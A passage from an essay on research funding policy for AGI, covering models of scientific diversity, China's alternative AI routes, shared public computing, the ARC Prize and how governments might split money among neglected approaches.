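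Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that limiting communication helps only when the problem is very hard, so this doesn't necessarily justify the secrecy of AI companies. With six scientists, the advantage of limiting communication shrank to about two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 53%. They consider the benefit of temporary diversity much more reliable and recommend finding other ways to achieve that diversity.

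Later research has also challenged Zollman's main historical example. Most stomach ulcers come from a bacterium, which Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered in the early 1980s. The usual account is that doctors had dropped the idea of a bacterial cause after a 1954 study of 1,180 people found no bacteria in the stomach. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) analysed papers from the decade before that study and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the idea. Earlier bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and others couldn't repeat their results. Surgeons, meanwhile, could relieve ulcers by cutting a nerve that controls stomach acid.

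The ulcer case therefore provides little evidence about sharing results too widely, but it still shows that a field can neglect the right answer for decades when another approach gives useful results. It doesn't show how many neglected ideas deserve support. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many different methods for helping teams solve problems are effective because they keep the teams' ideas varied for longer. But Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) argue in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor* that a well-known model by Weisberg and Muldoon failed to show that scientists should divide their labour at all.

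Funding different groups also doesn't guarantee different ideas, especially if they all ask the same AI for advice. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, simulated research teams making a series of choices, where the value of one choice could depend on the others. AI that gave every team the same advice helped only if the problem split neatly into parts and the teams used the AI in moderation. Otherwise the teams became alike too early and did worse in the long run. Advice tailored to each team's circumstances helped more reliably.

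### China's several routes

China's government comes closest to following the AGI-09 advice on a national scale, if *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) is right. The report, published by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, warns that Western companies have bet so heavily on LLMs that they may struggle to change course, and finds that China is investing in both LLMs and alternatives. In May 2023 Beijing's city government published a plan whose proposals for general AI were mostly about LLMs but also called for "exploring new paths", including robots that learn by acting and systems that imitate the brain. The city's Haidian district followed in 2024 with a three-year plan for AI in robots.

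The scientists behind these routes disagree about LLMs. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, compares work on them to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the Moon. He wants systems that set their own tasks and follow built-in values. Tang Jie, who founded the LLM company Zhipu, thinks scaling can still go much further but that models also need experience of the physical world. Zeng Yi, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, works on spiking neural networks, whose units exchange brief pulses much as brain cells do.

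Hannas and colleagues rely on public statements and research papers rather than budgets, so they can't say how much money each route receives. They reviewed 63 papers and chose 24 as examples of Chinese research on the weaknesses of LLMs. Several of the 24 are about better ways to prompt or fine-tune LLMs, which is work on the dominant approach. The Chinese government may also want alternatives for reasons that have little to do with reaching AGI sooner. Hannas and colleagues think LLMs are hard to censor, and that a system with values chosen by the state would suit the government better.

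The results so far give little sign that the other routes are ahead. DeepSeek released R1 in the same month as the CSET report, and by late 2026 LLMs were still China's best-known achievement in general AI. The robot route has produced an industry, and Chinese companies have sold thousands of humanoid robots, but that doesn't show that it leads to AGI. The brain-inspired route has partly merged with LLMs. In September 2025 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation announced SpikingBrain, a pair of language models that use spiking units. Its researchers converted an ordinary LLM from Alibaba into the smaller model, so they needed far less training text than they would have for a new one. The brain-inspired route benefited here from work on LLMs, which also suggests that the routes are less separate than they appear in the plans. Two or three years is too short to judge basic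 research, though, and the alternatives may have received far less money than LLMs.

Hannas and colleagues suggest that China could repeat in AI its success with solar panels, of which it makes at least 75% of the world's supply. But solar panels already worked when China decided to dominate the market, so the government could buy factories and wait for costs to fall. Nobody knows which alternative to LLMs works, so the solar industry is a better precedent for a crash programme to scale up a method that already works than for paying several groups to look for a missing idea.

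The report recommends that the US government support several approaches to general AI and watch Chinese research more closely. The case for supporting several approaches depends on how likely LLMs are to fall short and whether American researchers could quickly switch to another approach if they did, not on China.

### Grants, shared computing and prizes

Neural network research benefited from a small grant. In 2004, when most machine-learning researchers preferred other methods, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began a programme on neural networks under Geoffrey Hinton, with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio among its members. The programme kept a scattered group in contact until there was enough computing power and data for their methods to work well. It is probably the best example of what the AGI-09 respondents had in mind, though people remember it because it worked.

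Universities now need computing power as well as grants. In 2023 an American government task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers shared computing and data. That is about $430 million a year, or 2% of what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025. A smaller pilot began in January 2024, partly supported by Nvidia and Microsoft, which offered computing, and by OpenAI and Anthropic, which offered access to their models. Donations like these help researchers who study LLMs more than those who want to develop alternatives.

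Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully at the University of Bristol in July 2025, has about 5,400 AI chips. The whole machine would take around a year and a half to complete one training run of 10²⁶ calculations, the size that Kaplan thinks might be enough to stay at the frontier. Alternatively, more than 500 groups could use ten chips each. Sharing the chips this way is suited to testing many ideas, provided their promise can be seen at a small scale.

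Public computing makes research more varied only if somebody chooses the users with that in mind. Klinger and colleagues suggest that smaller universities may help preserve variety, but a committee that gives computing time to the most cited applicants would probably favour the prestigious ones. Klinger and colleagues also list new tests that capture the strengths of other designs, and public projects in areas where current methods work badly. Both would give researchers a reason to try other methods without an official having to pick the winning one.

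Prizes share that advantage, because the sponsor sets a goal and lets contestants choose the approach. In 2024 the ARC Prize offered $600,000 to the first team that scored 85% on Chollet's puzzles with limited computing power. The highest score was 55.5%, but the team behind it wouldn't publish its method and gave up its claim to a prize.

In 2025 the contest moved to the harder ARC-AGI-2. The winning team scored about 24% and again relied heavily on a language model. But the top paper prize went to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau for the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only seven million parameters that improves its answer step by step. It learned from puzzles alone and solved about 45% of the original puzzles and 8% of the harder ones. These scores are far below those of the best commercial systems, which use far more computing power. Still, the two results suggest that a prize for new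 ideas attracts more variety than a prize for the highest score, since contestants competing on score have good reason to start from the strongest existing tool.

Prizes pay only after the work is done, so a researcher with an unusual idea and no salary can't spend five years on it in the hope of winning $50,000. Prizes work best for people who already have a salary, so they can add to grants but not replace them.

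### Bad choices, thin budgets and private money

Klinger and colleagues describe three problems for officials who try to keep AI research diverse. Officials want quick economic results, so they are tempted to back whatever works best today, especially if they think their country is in a race. They also know less than the researchers who apply for money, who may exaggerate how original their work is. Finally, most public research budgets are small compared with those of large technology companies.

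The square-root example suggests that misjudging the odds within a short list does limited damage. Drawing up the list is harder. If the same 40% chance were spread over 40 rivals instead of four, the best possible division of the money would take 46 years on average instead of 8.3, so officials need to reject most proposals, and they may reject the right one. Some reformers suggest having experts remove the clearly bad applications and then drawing lots among the rest. Drawing lots can't identify the best idea, but it gives unfashionable ideas the same chance as the others in the draw.

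Whether small grants are enough depends on the approach. Krizhevsky needed two graphics chips, and Jolicoeur-Martineau's network was small enough for a university group to train. For ideas like these, a funder can give many small grants first and save most of the money for those that pass an agreed test. But other ideas, like transformers for image recognition, look poor until somebody tests them at a large scale. A small budget split among ten such ideas would probably be too little to show that any of them works, so a funder who suspects that scale matters should choose two or three and pay for large tests.

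The size of private budgets is a weaker objection than it seems. In the table's last row, the favourite gets 96% of $5 billion a year and each rival gets $50 million. Suppose a government adds $200 million a year. Giving it to the favourite brings AGI forward by about 18 days on average. Dividing it among the rivals doubles their budgets and cuts the expected time from 81 years to 41. Even if high pay and chip prices meant that the new money bought only a third as much work, dividing it among the rivals would save 20 years. The government only has to match what the neglected approaches already receive, which may be very little, rather than private spending on the favourite.

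This also means that a government should avoid funding rivals that investors already support. In an opinion piece, *The world needs to hedge its AI bets*, the business school professor Joshi (2025) urges investors to back smaller laboratories with different approaches. Investors have already backed such laboratories when the founders were famous. Public money would make more difference to a capable researcher with an unusual idea who is unknown to investors.

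Klinger and colleagues doubt that research grants alone could change the direction of such a large field. They suggest rules that would make companies pay for the failures of their systems, for environmental damage and for heavy use of personal data. Companies would then have a reason to look for methods without those faults. Such rules would reward approaches that were more reliable or used less energy, but not necessarily those more likely to reach AGI.

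Someone who fears AGI might object most strongly if spreading the money succeeded. A programme that supported every neglected approach would probably fund the brain-like AI that Byrnes wants to delay. A government that shared his fear could decline to fund that approach, or pay for research on its safety instead.
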